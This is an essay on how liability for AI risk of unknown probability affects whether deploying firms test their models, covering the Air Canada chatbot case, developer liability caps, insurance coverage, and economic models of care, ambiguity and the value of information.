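# How liability for unquantifiable AI risk affects whether deployers test their models

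## Who pays when a deployed AI system causes harm, and why the risk is hard to quantify

Liability for unquantifiable AI risk is a legal duty to pay for harm from an AI system when nobody can estimate well how likely that harm is. Much of it falls on deployers, which are firms that use an AI system in their own business or offer it to others, as distinct from the developers that train the underlying models. The usual argument for liability is that a firm will take more care to prevent harm if it must pay for it. For a deployer, the obvious precaution is evaluation, or testing, which means any check on how the system behaves in its intended use. Such checks range from benchmarks and audits to limited trials and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. But a firm that cannot estimate its liability may also drop the system, or keep it in use without examining it closely.

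### Following one loss

Suppose an online shop that sells heating appliances gives its customers an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as produce text. The agent answers questions about products and pays refunds. The shop built it on a model for which it pays the developer $60,000 a year. The agent wrongly tells a customer that a gas heater is safe to run overnight in a closed caravan, and the customer's family suffers injuries that a court values at $2 million.

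The family will probably seek compensation from the shop first. A much smaller claim against a deployer succeeded in Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page of the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The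 airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is weaker evidence about modern AI than its fame suggests.

The shop's liability depends on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The tribunal in the Air Canada case applied this rule and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes the main American forms. Commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, as are those who carry on abnormally dangerous activities for the harm that results. Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule that courts could plausibly extend to AI agents. The rule affects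 how testing helps the shop, because in a negligence case whether it pays may depend on its test records, while under strict liability a test helps only if the shop acts on the result.

Full liability, which can go with either rule, means that the firm owes damages for the whole harm, with no legal cap. But the firm may not be able to pay them all. If everything the shop owns is worth $500,000, it is judgment-proof beyond that sum and has little financial reason to care whether the damages come to $2 million or $20 million.

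After paying what it can, the shop turns to its supplier, but standard contracts limit how much it can recover. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude indirect and consequential damages and cap the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Anthropic were the developer, the shop would bear at least $1.94 million of the $2 million and would be lucky to recover the other $60,000. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", does not warrant that they are accurate, and makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether they suit its use, including whether a person should review them. To recover anything, the shop would therefore first have to find a promise that the developer had broken.

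The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement set a similar limit: the amount the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, with exceptions such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, holds a version dated January 2026 that keeps the twelve-month cap. The May 2025 agreement also required the customer to indemnify OpenAI, that is, cover its legal costs and damages, when a third party brought a claim related to an application the customer had built. The cap did not apply to indemnities. If the injured family had sued the developer instead of the shop, the developer could have recovered its legal costs and damages from the shop without that limit. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the customer's inputs and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

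The large exception is intellectual property, chiefly copyright. Both developers promise to defend business customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's rights, and to pay if the customer loses. This does not help the shop with a claim about a gas heater. Such promises were a normal selling point by the end of 2023. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, IBM and Adobe among the companies that had already made them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, in their November 2026 version, withdraw the protection for outputs if the customer ignored the safety features provided, or knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. The words "should have known" mean that a deployer cannot keep the protection simply by not checking for infringement.

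*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that suppliers' liability caps push the remaining risk onto deployers, and from them onto consumers. That is a fair reading of the standard forms, although a large customer can negotiate, and Anthropic allows for amendments that both sides sign. A contract between the shop and its developer also does not bind the family, who may sue the developer directly. Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system is not capable enough for its task, or pursues goals that conflict with the user's. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that in customer service the business should be liable instead, because it chooses to deploy the chatbot and can monitor it, while the consumer cannot tell which of the chatbot's promises the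 business has authorised. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question of who is liable as still wide open.

The last party that might pay is the shop's insurer. The shop probably has a general liability policy written without AI agents in mind. Such a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI losses, which insurers call silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies of this kind as of March 2026. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, and so has a stake in demand for it.) The shop's policy may well cover the heater accident up to its limit, unless the insurer has since added an AI exclusion, as a growing number are doing. If it has, the shop must cover the loss itself, and the family bears whatever the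 shop cannot pay.

### Why nobody can put a good number on it

An insurer that covers the shop against fire knows roughly how many shops burn down in a year, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often shopping agents give dangerous advice. Economists call it risk when the odds are known and ambiguity when they aren't. An example that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg shows the difference.

Suppose there are two urns, each with 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black, and the second holds red and black in an undisclosed proportion. A firm must draw one ball and pay $1,000 if it is red. With no reason to expect one colour over the other, the firm should put the chance of red at one half for both urns, so the expected loss is $500 from either. Yet many people would pay more to avoid drawing from the second urn, a preference called ambiguity aversion. If an insurer charged $550 to cover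 the loss from the first draw and $650 to cover the second, the extra $100 would be an ambiguity loading.

The firm can also learn about the second urn, and this difference matters more for testing. Twenty practice draws, with each ball put back, might suggest that red is rare in the second urn, but the firm would learn nothing about the first urn's contents from the same exercise. The value of information is how much better off the firm expects to be if it learns about the urn before deciding what to do.

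The odds of AI losses are unknown, and insurers have little experience from which to estimate them. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which applied nine standard criteria of insurability to generative AI. Generative AI failed three of them outright, because insurers could not establish how often losses occur or how large they might get, and could not see which models their clients run or whether the claimed controls exist. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy writing in Tufts Now, attributes insurers' lack of confidence partly to a lack of reliable data on incidents. One count that CSIS reports shows American lawsuits over generative AI growing by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but lawsuit counts are a poor substitute for incident data because they omit harms that the parties settled quietly and deployments in which nothing went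 wrong.

The risk is also hard to estimate because the models keep changing. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets it update its services periodically and requires it to give notice only when an update materially reduces what they can do. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. Insurers normally start with small limits and raise them as they see claims, but at this pace the claims come from systems that customers have stopped using. Trout and colleagues find that accuracy has been improving, though consistency has improved more slowly than capability, and firms are giving agents bigger jobs. Last year's losses are therefore a weak guide to whether newer models will cause more or less harm.

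AI claims also vary widely in size. The Air Canada award was less than a month's rent in Vancouver. At the other extreme, Tufts Now reports a Florida jury's award of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driving software, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. Both companies made the technology in dispute, so these sums show how large AI claims can get but don't predict what a shop using AI would owe. When very large losses are possible, small errors in the estimated probability can greatly change the expected cost. A $100 million loss with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 costs $1,000 a year on average. At one in 1,000, it costs $100,000 a year, and several years without a loss would hardly help anyone tell which probability was right.

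Finally, deployers' losses may be correlated because many of them use the same models. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments of large general-purpose models, according to Trout and colleagues. If a thousand firms each draw their own ball from the 50–50 urn, about half of them will pay, and an insurer covering them all can plan for it. If a single draw applies to all thousand, the insurer owes either nothing or $1 million. CSIS warns that one model failure could cause thousands of losses at unrelated firms, a pattern closer to terrorism or a pandemic than to ordinary accidents. This correlation would exist even if everyone knew the odds, but it also makes the odds harder to learn, because ten thousand uneventful deployments of one model don't provide ten thousand independent pieces of evidence that it has no hidden fault.

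### What the shop's own tests can tell it

Suppose the shop's testers ask the agent 3,000 realistic questions about heaters and get no dangerous answers. By ordinary statistics, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about one in 1,000. This is useful, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to use such results to set premiums in place of the missing claims data. But if the agent handles a million such questions a year, as many as 1,000 dangerous answers would still be consistent with the test result. The estimate also holds only for questions like the ones the testers asked and for the version of the model they tested.

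Testing helps less with a fault that every user of the model shares. The shop's testers might find it, and the shop could then have a person approve all safety advice, or change supplier. But only the developer can repair the model, and nothing the shop does changes the chance that a thousand other firms will file claims in the same week. Trout and colleagues in effect accept this division when they advise insurers to base each deployer's premium on its own evaluations but, for now, to exclude losses from failures at the model provider. A deployer could therefore test well and still have a liability that it can neither estimate nor insure.

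### Four ways to respond

Supporters of liability hope it will lead deployers to test more. More testing is worthwhile when the result could lead the shop to act differently, for instance by lowering the refund limit or rewriting the agent's instructions.

The shop can also practise avoidance, which means cutting back or giving up an activity because of the liability it brings. It might let the agent keep handling refunds but stop it giving product advice, or switch it off. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. Errors can harm a business even without a lawsuit, so the figure does not measure how much of the slowing is due to liability. Avoidance also does not always improve safety, because customers are worse off without the agent if it gave better advice than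 the shop's telephone staff.

Deliberate ignorance means keeping the agent running while choosing not to test it, so that no damaging knowledge exists. A report of dangerous answers that the shop read but did not act on would look worse in court than no report. Testing also carries classification risk, the chance that a test reveals the firm to be high-risk and so raises its costs or its premium. But ignorance may not protect a firm, because courts can consider what it should have known as well as what it knew.

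The shop can also carry on with a liability that insurers cover only in small part or not at all. CSIS doubts that many firms will accept such exposure, and argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an uninsured activity is in effect prohibited. Its own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover against a growing number of lawsuits, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, yet neither stopped selling AI. Both are rich companies with no other business to fall back on. A heater shop might be more cautious, though one with few assets has less to lose by continuing.

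The same firm can do all of this at once. The shop might test the refund function thoroughly, withdraw advice on gas appliances, never check whether the agent treats customers with foreign names worse, and have no insurance for any of it. Evidence that liability increases testing in one part of the firm would therefore not show that it does so elsewhere.

No study has directly measured how full liability for an AI risk of unknown probability changes how much deployers test. The available evidence is indirect and comes from economic models, experiments in which underwriters price hypothetical losses, field studies of pollution liability and cyber insurance, and early reports from the AI insurance market. These analogies have important limits. Underwriters filling in a questionnaire face a different decision from deployers considering whether to launch a product. A firm with a leaking tank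 can usually dig it up and inspect it, whereas a deployer rents a model that somebody else built and may change next month.

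## Models of care and premiums when probabilities are unknown

Economists usually study liability with an accident model, in which a firm decides how much to spend on care. If the firm spends x, an accident that costs L happens with probability p(x), which falls as spending rises. The cost to society is x + p(x)L, the spending on care plus the average harm. A strictly liable firm pays both parts, so the level of care that minimizes its own cost is also the efficient level, which minimizes the cost to society.

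Suppose the heater shop now has a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes a $10 million loss, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages. Each round of testing and repairs costs $22,000 and halves the chance of an accident. The first round lowers expected damages by $50,000, the second by $25,000 and the third by $12,500, so the shop buys only two. Negligence has the same effect if the court requires two rounds, because complying costs the shop $44,000 and frees it from damages, while stopping after one round would cost it $22,000 plus $50,000 in expected damages.

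This reasoning assumes that the shop can pay, cares only about average costs, and knows p(x). An AI deployer usually doesn't know p(x), and several economists have worked out what changes when a firm must choose its level of care without knowing it.

### A firm that doubts its own estimate

Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, gave the firm a best estimate of the probability but less than full confidence in it. Such a firm also gives some weight to the best and the worst things that could happen. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extended the model to accidents that victims can help to prevent. In their notation, δ is the firm's degree of doubt and α its pessimism. The firm puts weight 1 − δ on its best estimate and splits the remaining δ between the worst case, which gets the share α, and the best case, which gets 1 − α. If the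 best case is no accident and the worst is a loss of L, the firm behaves as if it expected to pay:

[(1 − δ)p + δα] × L

With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the shop's weight on the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108. It therefore treats a liability that averages $100,000 a year as if it averaged $1.08 million. The table shows how three kinds of precaution would change that figure.

| The shop's situation | Weight on the loss | Perceived yearly cost |
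|---|---|---|
| Trusts its 1% estimate | 0.01 | $100,000 |
| Doubts it (δ = 0.2, α = 0.5) | 0.108 | $1,080,000 |
| Doubts it less after a test (δ = 0.05) | 0.0345 | $345,000 |
| Doubts it, but halves the size of the loss | 0.108 | $540,000 |
| Doubts it, but halves the probability | 0.104 | $1,040,000 |

Halving the size of the loss saves $540,000, because it halves the worst case along with everything else. Halving the probability saves only $40,000, because nearly all of the perceived cost comes from the 0.1 weight that the shop places on the worst case, and care that leaves the worst case possible does not reduce that weight. A confident shop would count a saving of $50,000, but the doubtful shop gives its estimate a weight of only 80%. The second round of testing and repairs is likewise worth $20,000 to the doubtful shop, which is less than it costs. The doubtful shop therefore pays for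 one round where a confident shop would pay for two, however pessimistic it is, because α does not affect the value of a lower probability.

This result conflicts with the expectation that fear of liability will produce more testing. A pessimistic deployer in this model would pay a lot for a cap on the refunds an agent can issue, because the cap shrinks the largest possible loss. The same deployer would undervalue red teaming followed by repairs, because it mostly makes accidents rarer. The deployer can remove the whole $1.08 million only by making the accident impossible, for example by ending all advice on gas appliances.

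Testing can also make the firm more confident in its estimate. If a test confirmed the 1% figure and cut δ from 0.2 to 0.05, the perceived cost would fall by $735,000. The true expected damages would still be $100,000, since the test itself would prevent no accidents. But if the agent adds $500,000 a year to profits, the shop would switch it off before the test and keep it afterwards. In this example, a good test result works against avoidance. A firm deciding whether to test must also allow for a bad result, which this calculation leaves out.

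An optimist would react the other way. With α = 0, the doubtful shop perceives a cost of $80,000, and the confirming test raises it to $95,000. But few firms would count as optimists when losses are rare. Chakravarty and Kelsey call a decision-maker pessimistic if α is greater than the probability of the worst outcome, so a firm facing a 1% risk is pessimistic if its α is above 0.01. Even a shop with α = 0.05, which gives 95% of its doubt to the best case and 5% to the worst, would perceive a cost of $180,000, almost twice the true average.

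The figures also assume that the shop could pay $10 million. If it owned only $500,000, its worst case would be losing that sum, and the perceived cost would drop to $54,000. Cutting the harm from $10 million to $5 million would then save it nothing. Chakravarty and Kelsey concede that the worst case is often bankruptcy, and that the model gives no extra weight to large losses that a firm would survive but may still worry about.

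### Which liability rule copes better with doubt

Teitelbaum found that neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient under ambiguity. A pessimistic firm generally takes more care as its doubt grows, and an optimistic one takes less. The shop seems to contradict this by buying fewer rounds of testing, but its repairs don't reduce the size of the worst harm, whereas Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that care makes the harm smaller. They ask how a firm that doesn't know the probability of an accident could know how care affects it, and the question applies to AI deployers too. They expect most of their results to have counterparts when care changes the probability instead. The result about pessimists would not hold in that case if the worst case stayed possible and just as large, as it does after the shop's repairs.

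When care reduces the harm, strict liability can make a pessimist spend far too much. In one of Chakravarty and Kelsey's examples, each step of care removes the same amount of harm but costs more than the step before. If the example is scaled to the shop's 1% chance of losing $10 million, efficient care costs $250 and lowers expected damages by $500. The shop with δ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 would spend $29,160 to lower expected damages by $5,400.

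Negligence limits this overspending because a firm that meets the court's standard escapes liability and gains nothing by taking more care. A pessimist therefore stops at the standard. An optimist usually meets it too, since falling even slightly short would make the firm liable for the whole loss. In the same example with a 25% chance of an accident, even a complete optimist complies unless δ is above about 0.94. This is why Teitelbaum, like Chakravarty and Kelsey, considers negligence more robust to ambiguity. Under strict liability the firm has to use beliefs it doesn't trust to work out exactly how much care to take, while under negligence it only has to decide whether to comply.

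That advantage depends on the firm knowing the standard. Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that everyone is certain how the court measures it, which fits a speed limit better than a test of an AI agent. A deployer that cannot tell whether 3,000 test questions will satisfy a court faces ambiguity under negligence too. It may keep testing to be safe, or decide that no amount of testing will protect it.

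Negligence also applies only to conduct that a court can observe. Chakravarty and Kelsey add a choice that the court cannot see, such as the quality of the cement in an oil well or how intensively a firm carries on its activity. For the shop, this might be how many safety questions it lets the agent handle. Under strict liability, a pessimistic firm does less of the hidden activity than is efficient. Under negligence it does too much, because somebody else bears the harm once the firm has met the visible standard. Overinvestment in care may also lead firms to abandon projects that benefit society.

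Chakravarty and Kelsey propose combining negligence with punitive damages. If the firm has taken the required care and the harm is below a threshold, the victim bears it. Above the threshold, the firm pays the victim compensation for the harm plus a fine. An ambiguity-averse firm gives extra weight to the fine and so restrains its hidden activity. The victim treats the fine as good luck, does not count on it, and so stays careful too. But the right size of the fine depends on how ambiguity-averse the firm is, which a court would struggle to measure. Chakravarty and Kelsey acknowledge that a large fine might make the firm close down.

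### When strict liability does better

Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, reached a more favourable view of strict liability by treating ambiguity as a real burden that somebody has to bear. Franzoni reads Teitelbaum's model as treating ambiguity as close to an error of perception, which good law keeps from affecting decisions. Franzoni instead considers it reasonable to dislike odds that nobody can calculate. On this view, shifting the loss from the firm to the victim also shifts the discomfort of not knowing the odds, so lawmakers should consider which of them can bear it more easily.

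Franzoni's firm considers several possible probabilities and dislikes their being spread out. Its cost from ambiguity is approximately:

½ × θ × (variance of the possible probabilities) × (damages)²

Here θ measures ambiguity aversion, and a similar term covers ordinary risk. Care is now worth more to an ambiguity-averse firm if it narrows the range of possible probabilities, and less if it widens the range.

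Suppose the shop can either have a person check safety advice or install a new automatic filter. It thinks the person would reduce the chance of an accident to either 0.7% or 0.9%, and the filter to either zero or 1.4%, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The filter is safer on average, at 0.7% against 0.8%, but its variance is 49 times as large, and so is its ambiguity cost. A sufficiently ambiguity-averse shop would choose the person. Evaluation that narrowed the filter's range could reverse that choice, but Franzoni does not model evaluation. In the model, the uncertainty is part of the technology and nobody can resolve it.

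Franzoni finds that strict liability is better if uncertainty burdens the firm no more than the victim, either because the firm minds uncertainty less or because its estimates are more precise. Negligence is better if the victims mind uncertainty little enough, or if the harm is spread over enough of them. Spreading matters because the cost of uncertainty rises with the square of the loss. One firm that owes $10 million bears 1,000 times the combined uncertainty cost of 1,000 equally averse victims who each lose $10,000. By this reasoning, strict liability suits the heater accident, which would ruin one family, better than it suits a fault that overcharges a million customers by a few dollars.

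Franzoni suggests that big firms can often estimate product risks better than their victims can, and have better access to insurance, which would favour strict liability. This may be true of a large bank that deploys an agent, but not of a small shop that rents a model and has an AI exclusion in its insurance policy. Even where strict liability is the better rule, Franzoni finds that damages should be somewhat less than the full harm unless the firm is indifferent to uncertainty. Full damages give the firm the right incentive to take care but leave it with all the uncertainty, and shifting a little of that to the victim lowers the total cost.

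Franzoni and Chakravarty and Kelsey disagree partly because they model ambiguity differently. Chakravarty and Kelsey note that most of their results would hold in the smooth model of ambiguity, the type Franzoni uses, but that the robustness of negligence and their rule on punitive damages would not. They also judge efficiency by the probability that the court believes, arguing that a court may have data on similar accidents. That is plausible for asbestos or car crashes, but a court hearing one of the first cases about an AI agent would have little more to go on than the deployer. Franzoni's assumption that the doubt is genuine therefore seems closer to the deployer's position. This alone doesn't make strict liability the better rule for deployers, because the choice also depends on who can bear the doubt.

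A firm and its potential victims may each be confident in a different estimate of the risk. Franzoni (2022), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, considers the case where both estimates are consistent with the evidence. If the firm always thinks harm less likely than the victims do, the efficient rule is strict liability with damages above the actual harm. Suppose the firm puts the chance of an accident at 0.5% and its customers put it at 2%. Promising an extra $1,000 in damages costs the firm $5 on its own estimate and is worth $20 to a customer, so both gain if the firm adds $10 to the price. If the firm is more pessimistic than the victims, negligence is better, because the victims value the damages at less than the firm expects to pay. Franzoni names AI among the new products for which consumers' scepticism might justify higher damages.

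Efficiency here is judged by each side's own beliefs. If the customers are wrong, they have overpaid for damages they rarely receive. Franzoni also asks whether both sides could gain under some single shared belief, and finds that very high damages can fail this test because they may cause more spending on care than any belief would justify. Under strict liability, the firm also chooses its level of care based on its own view of what care achieves. A deployer that thinks testing hardly lowers the risk will test little, even if its customers know better. Under negligence, the efficient standard would be based on the victims' view, but a court would first have to find out what that view is.

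### How an insurer prices the same doubt

A deployer can pass its liability to an insurer, which must then set a premium without knowing the odds either. In *Ambiguity and insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2016), the insurer maximises its expected profit but must hold enough capital to keep its chance of ruin within a set limit, such as the 0.5% a year in the European Union's Solvency II rules. If forecasts disagree about that chance, the insurer weights the highest by α̂ and the lowest by 1 − α̂, and holds enough capital to bring the weighted average down to the limit. An earlier working paper with the same title (Walker and Dietz, 2012) used a stricter rule, equivalent to α̂ = 1, in which the insurer must hold enough capital to meet the limit under every forecast.

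Capital is expensive because investors want a return on it. The premium for a new contract is therefore:

expected loss + (cost of capital × extra capital the contract requires)

Suppose an insurer takes on a batch of policies covering deployers' ordinary mistakes. Forecasts of average yearly claims are spread evenly from $1 million to $3 million, with the same variation around the average in each forecast. Expected claims are $2 million. An insurer with α̂ = 0.75 sets its capital as if the average were 0.75 × $3 million + 0.25 × $1 million = $2.5 million, so it holds $500,000 more than it would if it knew the average to be $2 million. If capital costs 10% a year, the ambiguity loading is about $45,000, slightly less than $50,000 because the loading itself helps to cover losses. This assumes that the forecast that is worst for the new policies is also worst for the insurer's existing business.

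The loading would be zero at α̂ = 0.5, and at lower values the insurer would give a discount for ambiguity. Test results that narrowed the range to $1.6–2.4 million would cut the loading to about $18,000. The deployers would benefit only if the insurer saw the results, believed them and passed on the saving.

The loading in this example is only just over 2% of expected claims, but it can be far larger when many deployers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 of them for $1 million each against a hidden fault in that model, which would trigger all the claims at once. If the insurer knew that the yearly chance of this was 0.4%, the chance would be within the 0.5% limit. Leaving aside its other business, the insurer would then need no capital for the fault and could charge each deployer the expected loss of $4,000.

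If the forecasts instead range from 0.1% to 0.7%, still averaging 0.4%, an insurer with α̂ = 0.75 works with 0.75 × 0.7% + 0.25 × 0.1% = 0.55%, which exceeds the limit. It must then be able to pay the whole $100 million, and the premium rises to about $94,500 per deployer, although the expected loss hasn't changed. The premium jumps because the loss is all or nothing and the best estimate is just under the limit. If the insurer had known the chance was 0.6%, it would have needed the capital anyway, and ambiguity would have added nothing.

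Actual insurers may not price this way. Dietz and Walker offered their formulas partly because insurers often seemed to add loadings by rule of thumb. Bradley (2024) observes in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that prevailing pricing methods leave out ambiguity about the models. The model explains why a loading can be rational for an insurer that is not averse to ordinary risk, but experiments are needed to show how large loadings are in practice.

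Whether a deployer would pay the $94,500 premium depends on its attitude to ambiguity. With the same 0.4% estimate and δ = 0.2, a shop with α = 0.5 perceives the uninsured liability as costing $103,200 a year, so it buys the policy. A shop with α = 0.1 perceives a cost of $23,200, so it declines the policy and either goes uninsured or, if the agent earns less than $23,200 a year, stops using it. Neither shop could lower the premium much by testing its own deployment, because the fault is in the developer's model.

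## Models of when a liable firm chooses to test

Economists also treat testing as buying information, which is worth the money only if at least one possible result would change the firm's decision.

Suppose a large retailer is considering an AI agent that would earn $3 million over its lifetime. A sound agent would cause $0.5 million of harm, and one with a hidden fault would cause $10 million. The retailer thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault. It is strictly liable for all the harm, can afford to pay, and cares only about its average profit.

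Expected harm is $2.4 million, so deploying without a test brings an expected profit of $0.6 million. If the retailer first runs a test that always detects the fault, it deploys a sound agent for a profit of $2.5 million and drops a faulty one. Its expected profit before paying for the test is then 0.8 × $2.5 million = $2 million. The test is therefore worth up to $1.4 million, because it avoids a $7 million loss in one case in five.

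An AI deployer would struggle to defend the 20% estimate, and the value of the test depends on it. At a 2% chance of a fault, the test is worth only $140,000. Its value peaks at about $1.8 million when the chance is 26%, where an untested agent breaks even. Above 26%, the retailer would not deploy without a test, and testing is valuable because it may show that the agent has no fault and can be deployed. At 50%, the test is worth $1.25 million. A retailer that cannot estimate the chance precisely may still be able to decide whether to test, since a $500,000 test pays for itself at any chance between about 7% and 80%.

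Real tests miss faults and raise false alarms. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, note that such noisy information is worth less. If red teaming finds the retailer's fault only 60% of the time, its value drops from $1.4 million to $0.84 million. If it also wrongly fails a fifth of sound agents, its value drops to $0.44 million.

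Cheap precautions reduce the value of testing too. If paying staff $1 million to approve all safety advice made a faulty agent no more harmful than a sound one, the retailer could skip the test and earn $1.5 million. Testing first would let it pay for the staff only if the agent was faulty, which would raise expected profit to $2.3 million. The test is now worth $0.8 million, and a retailer can refuse to pay more than that without being careless.

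### Strict liability and negligence

A strictly liable retailer bears all the harm as well as the cost of the test, so it will buy the test at $1 million and refuse it at $2 million, which is also the best choice for society. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) and *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell 1992) both find that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to become informed. These models assume that firms care only about average outcomes and have no insurance.

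The result also holds only if the firm receives the whole benefit of its product. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider a seller whose customers keep part of the benefit. When demand is linear and the seller must disclose what it learns, information is worth exactly half as much to the seller as to society. They expect the seller to gain less from information than society does under strict liability too, though they show that it can sometimes gain more. A deployer whose customers gain a lot from its agent may therefore test too little even if it pays for every injury.

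Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence gives firms too much incentive to become informed, because a firm that learns what care the law requires, and takes it, escapes liability for any harm that remains. Suppose the retailer's staff who approve safety advice cost $2.2 million instead of $1 million. Hiring them for an untested agent would then be wasteful, since they would prevent only $1.9 million of harm on average, but hiring them for a faulty agent would still be worthwhile, and a court would expect it.

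The test's value then depends on how the court treats a firm that did not test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle compare several versions of negligence, three of which appear below alongside strict liability. Amounts are in millions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Liability rule | Expected profit with a test | Expected profit without one | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2.06 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
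| Negligence, where failing to test is itself negligent | 2.56 | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| Negligence, where the required care depends on the agent's true condition | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Negligence, where the required care depends on what the firm knew | 2.56 | 3.00 | −0.44 |

The test is worth $1.46 million to society under each of these rules. If the court looks at the agent's true condition, the test is worth $0.1 million more to the retailer than to society, because victims bear the $0.5 million of harm that remains after the retailer hires staff for a faulty agent. The retailer would therefore pay $1.5 million for the test, which is more than the test saves society.

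In these models, the case for deliberate ignorance is clearest when the court looks only at what the firm knew. The retailer would then refuse even a free test. An ignorant firm has no duty to hire the staff, so it deploys the agent, pays no damages and keeps the whole $3 million. A test could only give it a 20% chance of having to spend $2.2 million.

This result, however, depends on the staff being expensive. At the original price of $1 million, a court would expect even a retailer that had not tested to hire them. A test would then be worth $0.8 million to the retailer, because it would offer an 80% chance of avoiding that expense. A firm benefits from not testing only where a reasonable firm that did not know its risk would take little care.

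Under another rule that Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider, a firm that has not tested must take the same care as one that has, if becoming informed would have been worthwhile for society. Courts that ask what a firm should have known come closer to it. With this rule, getting free information never makes a firm worse off. But a court would have to judge in hindsight whether a test was worth running, and for a new kind of AI agent, the value of a test may be as hard to estimate as the danger.

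Firms can also pay to learn how courts make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell found that demand for this kind of advice is excessive under both strict liability and negligence. For example, a deployer might pay a consultant to find out which weak benchmark will impress a judge, which would help the deployer without making its customers safer.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

If the strictly liable retailer with no staff to check the advice can lose at most $2 million, because its owners withdraw profits as they arrive, a faulty agent brings in $3 million and costs it only $2 million in damages. The retailer therefore deploys the agent regardless of the test result, so the test is worth nothing to it. The agent is faulty in one case in five, and victims then go without $8 million of the compensation that the retailer owes.

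Shavell (1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*) showed that firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause may take too little care and engage in too many dangerous activities. For example, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Shavell's model does not include testing, but liability gives a firm no reason to prevent losses it will never pay for, or to test for the dangers that cause them.

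The test is worth nothing to the retailer unless it has more than $3 million to lose, because up to that point even a faulty agent is profitable. Each further dollar at stake adds 20 cents to the test's value, up to $1.4 million for a retailer that can pay $10 million. The test's value therefore depends on whether the agent's earnings stay in the business. If the retailer has $2 million of its own and keeps the agent's $3 million in earnings where victims can claim it, it has $5 million at stake and would pay up to $0.4 million for the test.

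A cheap remedy restores some of the incentive to test for a firm with little to lose. A retailer with $2 million at stake would rather spend $1 million on staff to fix a faulty agent and pay $0.5 million in damages than leave it alone and lose $2 million. The test is then worth $0.1 million, compared with $0.8 million for a retailer that can pay in full. Limited assets therefore reduce the incentive to test most when the fault is expensive to fix or the only remedy is to give up the product.

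Shavell also found that limited assets reduce a firm's care less under negligence than under strict liability. If the retailer has $2.5 million at stake and knows that its agent is faulty, it will spend $2.2 million on staff to escape liability for negligence. Under strict liability it won't hire them, because the staff and the remaining harm would together cost $2.7 million, more than it has at stake. But even under negligence, the retailer has little reason to find out whether the agent is faulty, since the test is worth only $60,000 even if the court bases its standard on the agent's true condition.

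### Requiring insurance

One remedy for limited assets is to make firms buy insurance, because they often won't buy it voluntarily. The retailer with $2 million at stake expects to pay $0.8 million in damages if it deploys untested, while full cover would cost at least $2.4 million. Most of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that a firm in this position never buys cover if it cares only about its expected costs, and that a risk-averse firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

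Suppose the law requires deployers to carry full insurance, and the insurer, knowing only that each agent has a 20% chance of being faulty, charges every deployer a flat $2.4 million. Victims are now compensated, but the test is again worth nothing to the retailer, which earns $0.6 million whether its agent is sound or faulty. If the insurer instead charges $0.5 million after a good test result and $10 million after a bad one, the retailer drops a faulty agent and the test regains its full value of $1.4 million.

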